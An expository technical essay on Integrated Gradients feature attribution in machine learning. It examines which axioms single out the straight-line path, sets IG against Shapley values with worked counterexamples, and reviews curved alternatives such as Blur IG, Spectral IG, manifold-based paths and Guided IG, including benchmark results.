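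Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer another path that never reverses direction. It replaces t with a power of t that depends on how far the feature has to move:

γᵢ(t) = x'ᵢ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²)

Two features with the same endpoints have the same exponent and so move together. Between (0, 0) and (1, 2), however, the exponents are 1 and 4, and the effect on the attributions for x₁ · x₂ is much larger:

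| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) | Coordinates at time t | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (t, 2t) | 1 | 1 |
| Lerma and Lucas | (t², t² + t) | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | (t, 2t⁴) | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry requirement. If two features are interchangeable in the model, swapping their baseline values and their input values must swap their attributions. This covers features with different endpoints, but it doesn't single out the straight line. Their counterexample uses the straight line for all but two pairs of endpoints. From (1, 0) to (2, 1), x₁ moves first, and from (0, 1) to (1, 2), x₂ moves first. These two paths are mirror images, so the stronger requirement holds. For the model x₁ · x₂ and the first pair of endpoints, the attributions are 0 and 2, compared with 0.5 and 1.5 on the straight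 line.

Nobody proposes these paths for practical use. Lerma and Lucas call theirs an artificial modification of the straight line and would not abandon the line without justification. The counterexamples show that symmetry alone doesn't guarantee the uniqueness claimed in 2017. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn establish uniqueness among monotone path methods by also requiring affine scale invariance.

### Paths that run along a corner

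Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) also state completeness for any function that is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, meaning that the points without one have zero total volume. Lerma and Lucas show that these conditions don't guarantee completeness.

One counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a function of one variable. It rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1, but equals ½ on the middle third of the interval, ¼ and ¾ on the middle thirds of the two remaining parts, and so on without end. The flat sections have a total length of 1, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Adding up the slopes gives an attribution of 0, although the output rises by 1. To exclude such functions, Lerma and Lucas require Lipschitz continuity, which means the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. Common networks meet this condition.

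The other problem can occur in ordinary networks. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the diagonal, where the function has a corner. The function still has slopes almost everywhere in the plane, because the diagonal has no area. Lerma and Lucas therefore also require slopes to exist at almost every point of the path itself.

Software doesn't report an error here because it uses a conventional slope at each corner, usually 0 for ReLU. A program can compute the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which gives all the credit to x₂, or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, which gives it all to x₁. The attributions sum to 1 in both versions, so the completeness check passes. But implementation invariance fails, because the two versions return the same output for every input and give different attributions.

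Lundstrom and Razaviyayn resolve the tie by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that can approximate ReLU as closely as desired. With softplus in either formula, the two slopes on the diagonal are equal and each feature receives 0.5.

Exact ties may be rare, but attributions can also change abruptly near them. If the input is (1.01, 1), x₁ is the larger feature all along the line and receives an attribution of 1.01, while x₂ receives 0. If the input is (1, 1.01), the attributions are reversed. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that IG's attributions may not be Lipschitz continuous in the input when the model contains ReLU or max functions, so a small change in the input can change the attributions disproportionately.

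### Shapley values as an average over paths

Shapley values, the best-known alternative to IG, average over many paths. To calculate them, we switch the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, credit each feature with the resulting change in output, and average these credits over all n! orders of the n features. Each order is a monotone path along the edges of the box between baseline and input. The average satisfies all the axioms in the 2017 argument, including symmetry, and is excluded only because the argument is restricted to single paths.

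Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). If x₁ is the number of bicycle frames and x₂ is the number of pairs of wheels, then one frame and three pairs of wheels make one bicycle.

- On the straight line (t, 3t), frames are always the scarcer part. The slope is 1 for frames and 0 for wheels, so IG attributes 1 to frames and 0 to wheels.
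- If the frame arrives first, there is no bicycle until the wheels arrive, so the wheels receive 1. If the wheels arrive first, the frame receives 1. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 each.

IG credits the bottleneck because adding wheels would not have made more bicycles at any point on the straight line. The Shapley values reflect that removing either part leaves no bicycle. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

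IG and Shapley values can also disagree about smooth functions. For F = x₁² · x₂, with all-zero baseline values, IG gives two thirds of the output to x₁ and one third to x₂, in proportion to their exponents, whatever the input. The Shapley values are equal, because the output stays at zero until both features have moved from the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider equal shares naive in the extreme case where the exponents are 100 and 1. That judgement assumes a feature deserves more credit for appearing more often in the formula. Someone who cares about which features are necessary for a nonzero output could reasonably prefer equal shares.

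Sundararajan and colleagues' other objections to Shapley values are practical. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so following even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than IG's usual number of steps. The orders also pass through mixtures of baseline and input that may be unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this could distort the attributions. The number of runs is a serious obstacle for images, but much less so for a table with ten columns, which has only 1,024 combinations to evaluate. The straight line can also pass through inputs unlike the training data, so that problem is not unique to Shapley values.

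Shapley values have an advantage at corners because they use only outputs, not slopes. For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), each feature's Shapley value is 0.5 however the program computes the maximum.

Economists have treated the choice between these methods as a choice of which requirements to impose. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin start with additive methods that satisfy the dummy axiom. Adding scale invariance and demand monotonicity leaves only methods based on one-at-a-time orders, the family that includes Shapley values. Adding scale invariance and average-cost pricing for interchangeable goods instead leaves only the Aumann-Shapley rule, which corresponds to IG.

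Under demand monotonicity, an agent who demands more never pays less. IG violates the equivalent requirement for features. With 10 frames and 9 pairs of wheels, wheels are the bottleneck and IG credits them with all 9 bicycles. With 30 pairs instead, the factory makes 10 bicycles and IG gives the wheels no credit, while their Shapley value rises from 4.5 to 5.

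## Conditions under which only the straight line remains

The 2017 argument fails because its basic axioms allow paths that reverse direction and its symmetry axiom allows some paths that bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix both problems by adding axioms, and they show that three other sets of axioms also leave only the straight line. Their proofs circulated from 2023 and appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

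### Excluding detours

In earlier work, Lundstrom and colleagues made the first repair by adding non-decreasing positivity to the basic axioms. Suppose an applicant earns more and owes less than the baseline applicant, and the credit model never lowers a score for either change. Neither feature can have lowered her score, so neither should receive a negative attribution.

This excludes the earlier detour around three sides of the square, which gave x₂ an attribution of −1 even though the output never decreases along any monotone path between the same endpoints.

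Adding non-decreasing positivity makes the theorem about paths correct. For models with continuous gradients, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a weighted average of attributions along monotone paths. The weights may depend on the baseline and the input, but not on the model.

Friedman's theorem covers only costs that never fall, but the proof extends it to models whose output can fall. For example, if a model's slope in x₁ can be as low as −3 and its other slopes are never negative, adding 3x₁ to the output produces a function that never falls, so Friedman's theorem applies to it. The added term depends only on x₁, so the dummy and completeness axioms assign its whole effect to x₁ on every path. By linearity, we can then subtract that effect, which leaves the original model's attributions as an average over the same paths.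 A change of coordinates handles baselines other than zero and features whose values decrease from the baseline to the input.

The result extends to ReLU networks wherever the attributions exist, provided that almost none of the averaged paths run along a corner.

Non-decreasing positivity is plausible, but there are reasons to give it up. A path through realistic photographs might have to brighten a pixel and then darken it again. Lundstrom and colleagues also point out that the values inside a network can rise and fall as the input moves in a straight line, so an existing method for crediting internal neurons uses paths that reverse direction.

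The theorem allows a large family of methods, including IG, Shapley values and every method that changes the features one at a time in a fixed order. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a given smooth path, only the path integral satisfies a few axioms about what an attribution along that path means. This leaves only the choice of path open, but the proof's assumptions can fail if the path crosses itself, because the model has the same slopes on both visits to the crossing.

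### Why every path becomes a copy of the diagonal

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance and symmetry to choose among single monotone paths. Scale invariance gives all of a method's paths the same shape, and symmetry makes that shape a straight line.

Suppose a model estimates the price of a flat. The floor area goes from 50 square metres in the baseline to 80 in the input, and the building's age goes from 40 years to 10. We can replace the area with (area − 50)/30 and the age with (40 − age)/30, so that both go from 0 to 1. We can rescale any baseline and input this way if every feature differs between them, and the path then starts at (0, …, 0) and ends at (1, …, 1).

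Scale invariance requires the attributions to stay the same when the inputs' units change. The method's path from all zeros to all ones therefore determines its attributions for every other pair of endpoints. Its other paths can all be treated as copies of this one, stretched or flipped along each axis.

This eliminates the bent paths that satisfied symmetry, because their shape depended on how far each feature moved. On Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's curved path from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the attributions for the model x₁ · x₂ are 0.4 for x₁ and 1.6 for x₂. If we measure x₂ in units twice as large, the input becomes (1, 1) and the model becomes 2 · x₁ · x₂. Their formula then produces a straight path, and each feature's attribution is 1.

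Scale invariance alone does not single out the straight line. The rule "x₁ moves first, then x₂" is also scale-invariant, since its path has the same shape in all units. For the function x₁ · x₂ with an all-zero baseline, this rule always gives x₁ an attribution of zero.

Symmetry determines the basic path. All features start at the same value on this path and end at the same value, so the symmetry requirement applies to every pair of interchangeable features. As in the 2017 proof, suppose x₁ and x₂ both go from a to b on some stretch of the path, with x₁ ahead of x₂ in between. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace the faulty function with one that equals x₁ · x₂ when this product is between a² and b², and is constant outside that range. The new function's output changes only on this stretch.

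The slope in each feature is the value of the other, so the feature that lags behind again receives more:

A₁ = ∫ x₂ dx₁ < ∫ x₁ dx₁ = (b² − a²)/2 = ∫ x₂ dx₂ < ∫ x₁ dx₂ = A₂

The unequal attributions violate symmetry, so no feature can ever be ahead of another, and the basic path must be the diagonal. Stretching the diagonal gives the straight lines between all other endpoints. Features at their baseline value do not affect the argument, because a monotone path does not move them and gives them zero attribution.

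The theorem assumes a single path. Shapley values and the average of IG and Shapley values also satisfy scale invariance and symmetry. That average attributes 7/12 of x₁² · x₂ to x₁ and 5/12 to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restrict the search to single paths because they require the least computation. That is a good reason to use the line for a deep network, but it doesn't show that averaging over several paths gives worse attributions.

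### Three characterizations that do not start from a path

The other three characterizations start with all attribution methods that use a baseline and narrow them down to IG. None of their premises involves a path, although Sarpong and Commey write that every characterization of IG fixes the path in advance.

| Distinctive premise | Other premises |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
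| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy |
| Division of products by exponent | Convergence of Taylor approximations |

**Proportionality** requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. It is the average-cost pricing condition that Friedman and Moulin used for interchangeable goods.

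Suppose a project makes no profit on the first 3 million euros invested and one euro of profit on every further euro. One investor contributes 1 million and another 3 million, so the profit is 1 million. Proportionality gives them 250,000 and 750,000 euros, as IG does. Shapley values give each of them 500,000, because neither investment would have made a profit alone.

Together with scale invariance, proportionality covers any model that transforms a weighted sum of features, as logistic regression does. Suppose such a model predicts loan defaults by converting log-odds into a probability. The baseline applicant has log-odds of −2. The actual applicant's debts add 3 and her missed payments add 1, which brings her to 2. The probability of default rises from 0.12 for the baseline to 0.88 for her, and proportionality splits this increase of 0.76 three to one, giving 0.57 to debts and 0.19 to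 missed payments.

This example also gives a reason to doubt proportionality. The debts raise the probability by 0.61 whether they change first or last, so someone who wants to know their effect could reasonably expect 0.61, but proportionality requires 0.57. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the condition seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and that whether it is suitable depends on the application.

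**Symmetric monotonicity** constrains the attribution per unit of change, Aᵢ/(xᵢ − x'ᵢ). It compares two features, which may belong to the same model or to different models. If the slope for the first feature is never greater than the slope for the second anywhere between baseline and input, the first feature's attribution per unit must not be greater than the second's. A feature that doesn't change must receive zero attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn adapt the proof from a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young.

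When two slopes are equal everywhere, the condition forces equal attributions per unit. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), that determines how to divide x₁² · x₂:

1. The model x₂³/3 depends only on x₂, so dummy and completeness give x₂ the whole output, ⅓.
2. The slope of x₁ · x₂² in x₁ is x₂², which is also the slope of x₂³/3 in x₂. Hence x₁ receives ⅓ of x₁ · x₂², and completeness leaves ⅔ for x₂.
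3. The slope of x₁² · x₂ in x₁ is 2x₁x₂, which is also the slope of x₁ · x₂² in x₂. Hence x₁ receives ⅔ of x₁² · x₂, and x₂ receives ⅓.

These are IG's attributions. Similar steps work for every product of powers, and linearity extends the result to all polynomials. Polynomials can match the slopes of a smooth model as closely as we like, so monotonicity extends the result to smooth models. For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity as a condition or compare the effects of small finite steps instead of slopes.

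The weak point is the comparison between different features. In step 2, a path method adds up x₂² over the movement of x₁ for one model and over the movement of x₂ for the other. The two sums agree for every possible slope only if x₁ and x₂ move in proportion, as they do along the straight line. Shapley values give ½ and ⅓ here because they move the features one at a time. Users have no reason to accept this axiom unless they see a reason for features to move together.

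**Division by exponent** starts from a simple model and asks what a fair split would be. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use

F = (x₁ − x₁')¹⁰⁰ · (x₂ − x₂')

with an input that exceeds the baseline by 2 in both features. The output rises from 0 to 2¹⁰¹. On the straight line both differences equal 2t, so the slope in x₁ is 100 · (2t)¹⁰⁰. Its average is 100 · 2¹⁰⁰/101, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives x₁ a share of 100/101. The remaining 1/101 goes to x₂. Shapley values give half to each.

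The 100-to-1 split reflects how strongly the output responds to each feature. A 1% increase in the first difference multiplies the output by about 2.7, while the same increase in the second multiplies it by only 1.01. But the exponents depend on how the developers define the features. If they replace x₁ with the feature z = (x₁ − x₁')¹⁰⁰, the model becomes z · (x₂ − x₂') and IG divides the output equally between z and x₂.

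The premise also nearly assumes the conclusion. Every polynomial is a sum of such products, so a rule for the products, together with linearity, determines the attributions for all polynomials. To extend the result beyond polynomials, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use Taylor approximations, which are polynomials built from the model's derivatives at the baseline. They require the attributions for these approximations to converge to those for the model.

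Their claim that the approximations and their slopes converge for every analytic function isn't true in general. The sigmoid, which turns log-odds into probabilities, is analytic, but with baseline 0 its approximations converge only for inputs between −π and π. For an input of 4, IG gives the sigmoid's single feature 0.48. For the approximations of order 1, 3, 5 and 7 it gives 1, −0.33, 1.8 and −1.65, and the swings keep growing. IG therefore fails the condition as stated. The theorem holds for models whose Taylor approximations and slopes converge all the way from the baseline to the input. Other smooth models need a different kind of polynomial approximation.

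### The argument from a change of basis

*Interpretability*, a 2024 blog post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a different argument for the straight line. It concerns attribution between the layers inside a network, where the axes used to describe a layer's values are largely arbitrary.

The post adds one requirement to implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity. If the axes are rotated so that the input differs from the baseline along only one of them, that axis must receive the whole attribution, and the others must receive zero because the input and baseline match along them.

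For two features that both go from 0 to 1, suitable axes are their sum, which goes from 0 to 2, and their difference, which is 0 at both ends. Suppose F = x₁² · x₂ and x₁ moves first. On the new axes, the attributions along this same path are 7/6 for the sum and −1/6 for the difference. On the straight line, the difference is 0 throughout, so it receives zero and the sum receives 1.

The requirement can rule out a monotone path method only if the method's path through the space stays the same when the axes change. If the method instead chooses a new monotone path on the rotated axes, the difference starts and ends at 0, so a monotone path keeps it at 0 throughout. Every monotone path method then passes, including the one that changes x₁ first. A fixed path is an unstated premise of Apollo Research's proof sketch.

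The sketch uses the test function u · exp(−zv²), where u is the distance travelled in the direction of the straight line and v is the distance from it. The function rises along the line and falls off sharply on either side, more steeply for larger z. According to the sketch, a monotone path that leaves the line gives a positive attribution to at least one direction across the line, and monotone paths never produce negative attributions, so nothing can cancel the positive one in an average.

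That last claim is false in general, as the −1/6 shows. The sketch can be repaired by adding up the attributions to all directions across the line. For this test function, their total on a monotone path is

∫ (1 − exp(−zv²)) du

Because u never decreases along a monotone path, this total is never negative, and it is positive whenever the path leaves the line. An average over monotone paths can therefore give zero to every direction across the line only if all of its paths are straight. Apollo Research's argument has another gap at the start, where it relies on Friedman's theorem to exclude everything except averages of monotone paths. The four axioms don't exclude the alternatives for neural networks, so the argument also needs non-decreasing positivity.

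A more direct argument requires no test function. Suppose a rule determines a path from its two endpoints alone, and must give the same path whatever coordinates we use, including coordinates that mix the features. Let the endpoints be (0, 0) and (1, 1), and suppose the path passes through (1, 0). Now double every point's distance from the diagonal. The endpoints don't move, so the rule must give the same path. But (1, 0) moves to (1.5, −0.5), and repeated doubling would move it off any path of limited extent. Only points on the straight line between the endpoints stay fixed under all such transformations.

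Averages of monotone paths fail too. If doubling all distances from the line left the average unchanged, the mean distance would equal twice itself and so be zero.

Rescaling one feature at a time can't do this, because only the trivial rescaling keeps both of a feature's endpoints in place. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore needed symmetry as well. But the more direct argument has to assume that mixtures of features describe the input as well as the original features do. This makes sense for a hidden layer without natural axes, but much less for a table with columns for age and income, where few people would want the attribution to "0.6 times age plus 0.8 times income".

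### Whether attributions have to add up

One commenter on the post rejected an earlier step of the argument. He saw no reason to care about the slope at the baseline and did not think that attributions need to satisfy completeness. In his view, no sensible method achieves completeness, and neither does attribution in general, such as when people assign credit for a decision.

The tentative reply was that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised, and that numbers without some bound hardly count as attributions. It added that the title deliberately calls IG a decent attribution method rather than "the correct attribution method".

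However, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. The path that looped ten times around the square gave attributions of 10.5 and −9.5, which add up to 1 as required. A monotone path limits the size of each attribution to at most the feature's change multiplied by the steepest slope in that feature between baseline and input.

Without completeness, one could measure how much the output falls when each feature returns to its baseline value. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), with an all-zero baseline, returning either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1. Both numbers correctly measure the effect of removing a feature, but they add up to twice the output, so they can't serve as shares of it. Apollo Research itself gives up completeness when it combines attributions from many inputs by taking the square root of the average squared attribution, and it reports that this seems to work in practice.

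Without completeness, IG is no longer the only method that meets the conditions, though the straight line may still be required. Samet and Tauman's other conditions still require slopes from the line but don't determine how much weight each slope gets. Someone who doesn't care about the slope at the baseline could put all the weight on the slope at the input, which brings back the saturation problem.

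### Straight in which units?

These arguments all depend on the features' scales, though conversions such as Celsius to Fahrenheit make no difference. Many other conversions change where the halfway point falls. Suppose a car's fuel consumption rises from 5 to 20 litres per 100 kilometres. Halfway along a straight line, it is 12.5 litres per 100 kilometres. In kilometres per litre, the same change is from 20 to 5, and the halfway point is 12.5 kilometres per litre, or 8 litres per 100 kilometres.

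Switching to logarithms changed the attributions only slightly in the earlier example, but the effect can be large. Let F = x₁ · x₂, with baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 100), so F increases by 199. On the straight line in the original units, x₁ changes by 1 and the slope of F with respect to x₁ averages 50.5, while x₂ changes by 99 and the slope with respect to x₂ averages 1.5.

If the developers use logarithms, the model computes the same output as exp(ln x₁ + ln x₂), which depends only on the sum of the two new features. IG then divides the gap in proportion to ln 2 and ln 100, or about 0.69 to 4.61:

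| Scale on which the path is straight | Halfway point in original units | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | (1.5, 50.5) | 50.5 | 148.5 |
| Logarithms | (1.41, 10) | 26 | 173 |

Both rows satisfy proportionality, symmetric monotonicity and affine scale invariance on their own scale. The axioms therefore can't tell us which row to use.

The economist Yves Sprumont proposed a stricter condition in *Ordinal cost sharing* (1998), an ordinality axiom that requires cost shares to stay the same under essentially all increasing transformations of the measuring scales. He used it to characterise the Shapley-Shubik rule, the counterpart of Shapley values in cost sharing, and noted that the Aumann-Shapley rule does not satisfy it.

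The reason is similar to the argument about distances from the line. We can stretch part of a feature's scale and compress the rest, which keeps the endpoints fixed but can move any value between them. This can shift a point off a path whenever two or more features are partway through their changes. Only paths that change one feature at a time always stay the same, and averaging equally over all orders gives Shapley values. In the example, x₁ receives 1 if it changes first and 100 if it changes last, so its Shapley value is 50.5 on both scales.

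Making attributions independent of all such scales therefore requires giving up the straight line. Someone who considers one scale natural can still use a straight line on that scale, which need not be the scale of the inputs. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses the model to derive a measure of distance and follows the shortest paths under that measure, which generally look curved on the original axes.

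### What "canonical" means for the straight line

The straight line is canonical in that several sets of stated premises each allow only that path. This is more than the 2017 argument established, and it is useful because a critic now has to say which premise they reject. Someone who cares about which features are necessary for an output can reject division by exponent, and someone able to average over many paths can reject the restriction to a single path.

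Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists, and they cite Friedman and Moulin's finding that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. In their opinion, the distinctive axioms indicate the settings in which IG is preferable, and other settings may call for axioms that exclude it.

The attribution is also unique only for a given baseline, which the user has to choose. In the earlier example, four baselines with the same output gave x₁ four different attributions. Each is the only one the axioms allow for its baseline, and the axioms provide no basis for choosing among the baselines. Apollo Research likewise reports that it has no principled way to choose one. So a lender that calls its attributions canonical would still have to state which applicant it used as the baseline, and whether the model received income in euros or its logarithm.

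## What the straight line passes through, and the curved alternatives

The axioms that single out the straight line don't depend on which inputs lie on it. But IG computes all its gradients at those inputs, and most proposals for a different path are based on objections to them.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Halfway along the line from a black image to a photograph, the network receives a copy of the photograph at half brightness. If the baseline is another photograph, as it can be in Expected Gradients, the halfway point looks like a double exposure. In tabular data, it can be an applicant whose home ownership is 0.5, where 0 means no and 1 means yes. Few or no such off-distribution inputs appear in the training data, so the model's gradients there may have little to do with how it treats real cases.

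Suppose a lender's model uses two features, each 0 or 1: x₁ for owning a home and x₂ for having a job. The functions x₁ · x₂ and x₁² · x₂ return the same output for every possible applicant. For an applicant who has both, with an applicant who has neither as the baseline, IG gives each feature ½ under the first function, but gives x₁ ⅔ and x₂ ⅓ under the second. The difference comes entirely from fractional values that no applicant can have, and the two functions would fit any training data equally well.

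It is harder to establish how much this distorts explanations of real networks. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) argue that the line is prone to cross regions with irregular slopes, but they do not measure how unusual the images on it are. They also expect paths far from the line to be more likely to reach off-distribution images, so they see realism as partly a reason to stay close to the line.

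### A flat output with steep slopes

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured saturation along the line from a black image to a photograph. They plotted the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the output changes as the path advances, and the size of the gradient, which combines the slopes of all the pixels whether or not the output is changing. After the first 30% of the line, the directional derivative stayed close to zero while the gradient remained large.

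Both can be true because the directional derivative is a sum over pixels, and large positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose two background pixels each brighten by 1 along the path, and the output's slopes with respect to them are +5 and −5 throughout. Their effects on the output cancel, but IG still gives them attributions of 5 and −5. If the output is a probability, the gap is at most 1, so these two pixels would dominate the map. The attributions still sum to the gap, so the completeness check passes.

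Noise of this kind accumulates along the path because the gradients at different steps tend to point in similar directions. Kapishnikov and colleagues found this by comparing the gradients at 10%, 50% and 90% of the way with those at all other steps. If the slopes changed sign at random, the noise would mostly average out. With 200 steps and a slope of +5 or −5 at each, a pixel's attribution would typically be only about 0.35 from zero.

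The steep slopes probably have the same source as adversarial examples. Very close to a point on the line, there are images with a much higher score and others with a much lower one. The output must change steeply toward those images, even though the line doesn't run in those directions.

Calling this noise is an interpretation, since the slopes are real properties of the network. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore devised a test that doesn't depend on what the map looks like. They took a path from an image through two random points and back. Reversing a closed path gives attributions that cancel the originals, so they defined the correct attribution of each pixel as zero. Over 10,000 such loops, the mean squared error of their own method, Guided IG, was 19% to 28% of IG's, depending on the network. But a method that always gave every pixel zero would score perfectly, so part of the difference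 may only mean that Guided IG's attributions are smaller.

### When nearby inputs get opposite attributions

IG can also change abruptly when the input barely moves. The earlier example with the maximum of two features showed the credit switching from one to the other. Lundstrom and colleagues prove the general point with F = |x₁ − x₂| and baseline (0, 0), where the attributions reverse although the output stays the same:

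| Input | Output | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | −1 | 1.01 |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 |

The lines to the two inputs pass just on opposite sides of the corner at x₁ = x₂, so the attribution to x₁ differs by 2 however close together the inputs are.

Lundstrom and colleagues also show when this can't happen. Let M be the steepest slope in feature i, and R the width of that feature's range. Suppose that moving a point by a distance d never changes the gradient by more than L · d. Moving the input by d then changes the attribution to feature i by at most

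(M + R · L/2) · d

The first term comes from the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ, which changes by at most d and multiplies an average slope of at most M. The second comes from the change in the slopes. A point a fraction t of the way along the line moves by t · d, so its slope changes by at most L · t · d. The average of t is ½, so the average slope changes by at most L · d/2, and this is multiplied by a feature difference of at most R.

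For a smooth model the bound is finite, but it can still be large. Replacing |x₁ − x₂| with √((x₁ − x₂)² + 0.01²) removes the corner. If both features range from 0 to 1, the bound is then about 101 · d, which allows the attribution to change by 1 when the input moves by 0.01.

### Sharpening a blurred image

In 2020, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan proposed Blur IG, which replaces the fading photograph with one that comes into focus. The path starts at the baseline, a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, and ends when no blur is left. At each step, the method reduces the blur slightly, multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's change, and adds the result to that pixel's attribution (Singhi and Kumari, 2024, *Strengthening Interpretability*).

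A blurred photograph looks more like something a camera could produce than a double exposure does. The blurring path depends only on the photograph, so completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance still hold.

But a pixel's brightness can now reverse direction along the path. Take a bright dot inside a dark ring on a bright background. Under a wide blur, the dot's centre is roughly as bright as the background. As the blur narrows, the ring darkens the centre, which then brightens again at the end. Non-decreasing positivity is therefore no longer guaranteed. Symmetry also fails, because two interchangeable pixels with equal starting and final values can change differently in between if their neighbours differ.

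Blur IG applies only where neighbouring features are related, as in images. Zhuo and Ge (2024) point out in *IG²* that it can't be used on tabular data.

### Coarse structure first

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* describes a path that also moves from coarse to fine, but can start from a black image. The method, Spectral IG, subtracts the baseline from the photograph and treats each colour channel of the difference as a matrix. Singular value decomposition then splits each matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each of which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers and scaled by a strength σ. The strongest patterns usually hold the broad shapes, and the weakest hold texture and noise.

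The path fades in the strong patterns before the weak ones. Pattern i starts to appear at time sᵢ and is complete at time eᵢ, where σ₁ is the strength of the strongest pattern:

sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁), eᵢ = sᵢ + ω

The user sets the overlap ω, and the paper uses 0.4. At that value, the strongest pattern appears between 0 and 0.4 along the path, a pattern half as strong appears between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest appears between 0.6 and 1. With ω = 1, all patterns appear together and the path is the straight line.

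The paper adds the strongest patterns first because this gives the closest possible approximation to the difference for a given number of patterns. It acknowledges that this argument concerns the path and doesn't show that the attributions are faithful to the model.

The paper also claims that Spectral IG keeps all of IG's axiomatic guarantees, but this goes too far. Its symmetry proof covers mirror images and quarter turns: if flipping the photograph never changes the output, flipping it also flips the attribution map. The symmetry-preserving property concerns any two interchangeable pixels. A 2 × 2 image with a black baseline shows the difference:

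| Pixel | Baseline | Strongest pattern alone | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The two top pixels have equal endpoints but follow different routes, so they can receive unequal attributions even if the model treats them alike. The top left pixel goes past white and comes back, which takes the path outside the range of valid images. The bottom right pixel brightens and then returns to black. This lets a black pixel receive some attribution even with a black baseline, where IG would always give it zero, but non-decreasing positivity can then fail.

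Spectral IG's path does not depend on the model, so the method still satisfies linearity. It takes slightly longer than IG, at 1.21 seconds per image compared with 1.05. In a small trial on text, it came close to IG's scores only when the overlap was large enough to make the path nearly straight.

### Keeping to realistic images

A more direct way to avoid off-distribution inputs is to produce the intermediate images with a generative model. Enhanced Integrated Gradients (EIG) and Manifold Integrated Gradients (MIG) both use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild images from them. The space of these codes is called the latent space.

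EIG and MIG first convert the baseline and the input into codes. EIG draws a straight line between the two codes, while MIG follows a shortest path that takes the curvature of the latent space into account. The autoencoder turns each intermediate code back into an image, and the user measures the model's slopes at that image. Along such a path, a dog might gradually change its pose or breed rather than fade in evenly. A more recent method, Denoising Diffusion Path, takes its intermediate images from a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators.

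These paths depend on the generative model but not on the model being explained, so linearity, dummy and implementation invariance still hold. Pixels can brighten and then darken along the path, so non-decreasing positivity and symmetry are no longer guaranteed. Completeness can also fail for the original image, because an autoencoder rarely reconstructs a photograph exactly. Unless the path also includes the step from the reconstruction to the original, the attributions sum to the difference between the explained model's outputs for two reconstructions.

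The user also has to trust a second network, the autoencoder. If it never learned to reproduce a rare symptom, none of the intermediate scans will show that symptom properly, even if the diagnostic model responds to it.

### Moving the least sensitive features first

Guided IG lets the explained model choose the path. It starts at the baseline and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the slope of the output in every feature.
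2. Among the features that have not reached their input values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move only those features towards their input values.
4. Add each one's slope times its change to its attribution.

Features with steep slopes move only when their slopes have fallen or no other features are left to move. Kapishnikov and colleagues derive this rule from the goal of finding the path with the smallest possible sum of absolute contributions. Finding that path exactly would require knowing the model's output everywhere, so they instead take whichever step adds least to the sum each time.

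The path can deviate far from the straight line. To limit this, the user can place anchors, evenly spaced points on the line that the path must pass through. With more anchors, the result becomes more like IG.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the method with a black baseline and 200 steps on two large photograph collections, ImageNet and Open Images, and on 165 retina photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. They measured how well the attributions separate the pixels that people had marked as relevant from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

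| Images and network | IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.706 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retina photographs, Inception | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

On the retina photographs, Guided IG without anchors did worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the network at all, which scored 0.643. A second measure tracks how quickly the network's confidence recovers as the highest-ranked regions appear. On Open Images, Guided IG scored 0.634 without anchors and 0.734 with 40 anchors, while IG scored 0.694. Anchors therefore make a large difference, and the best number of them varies by task.

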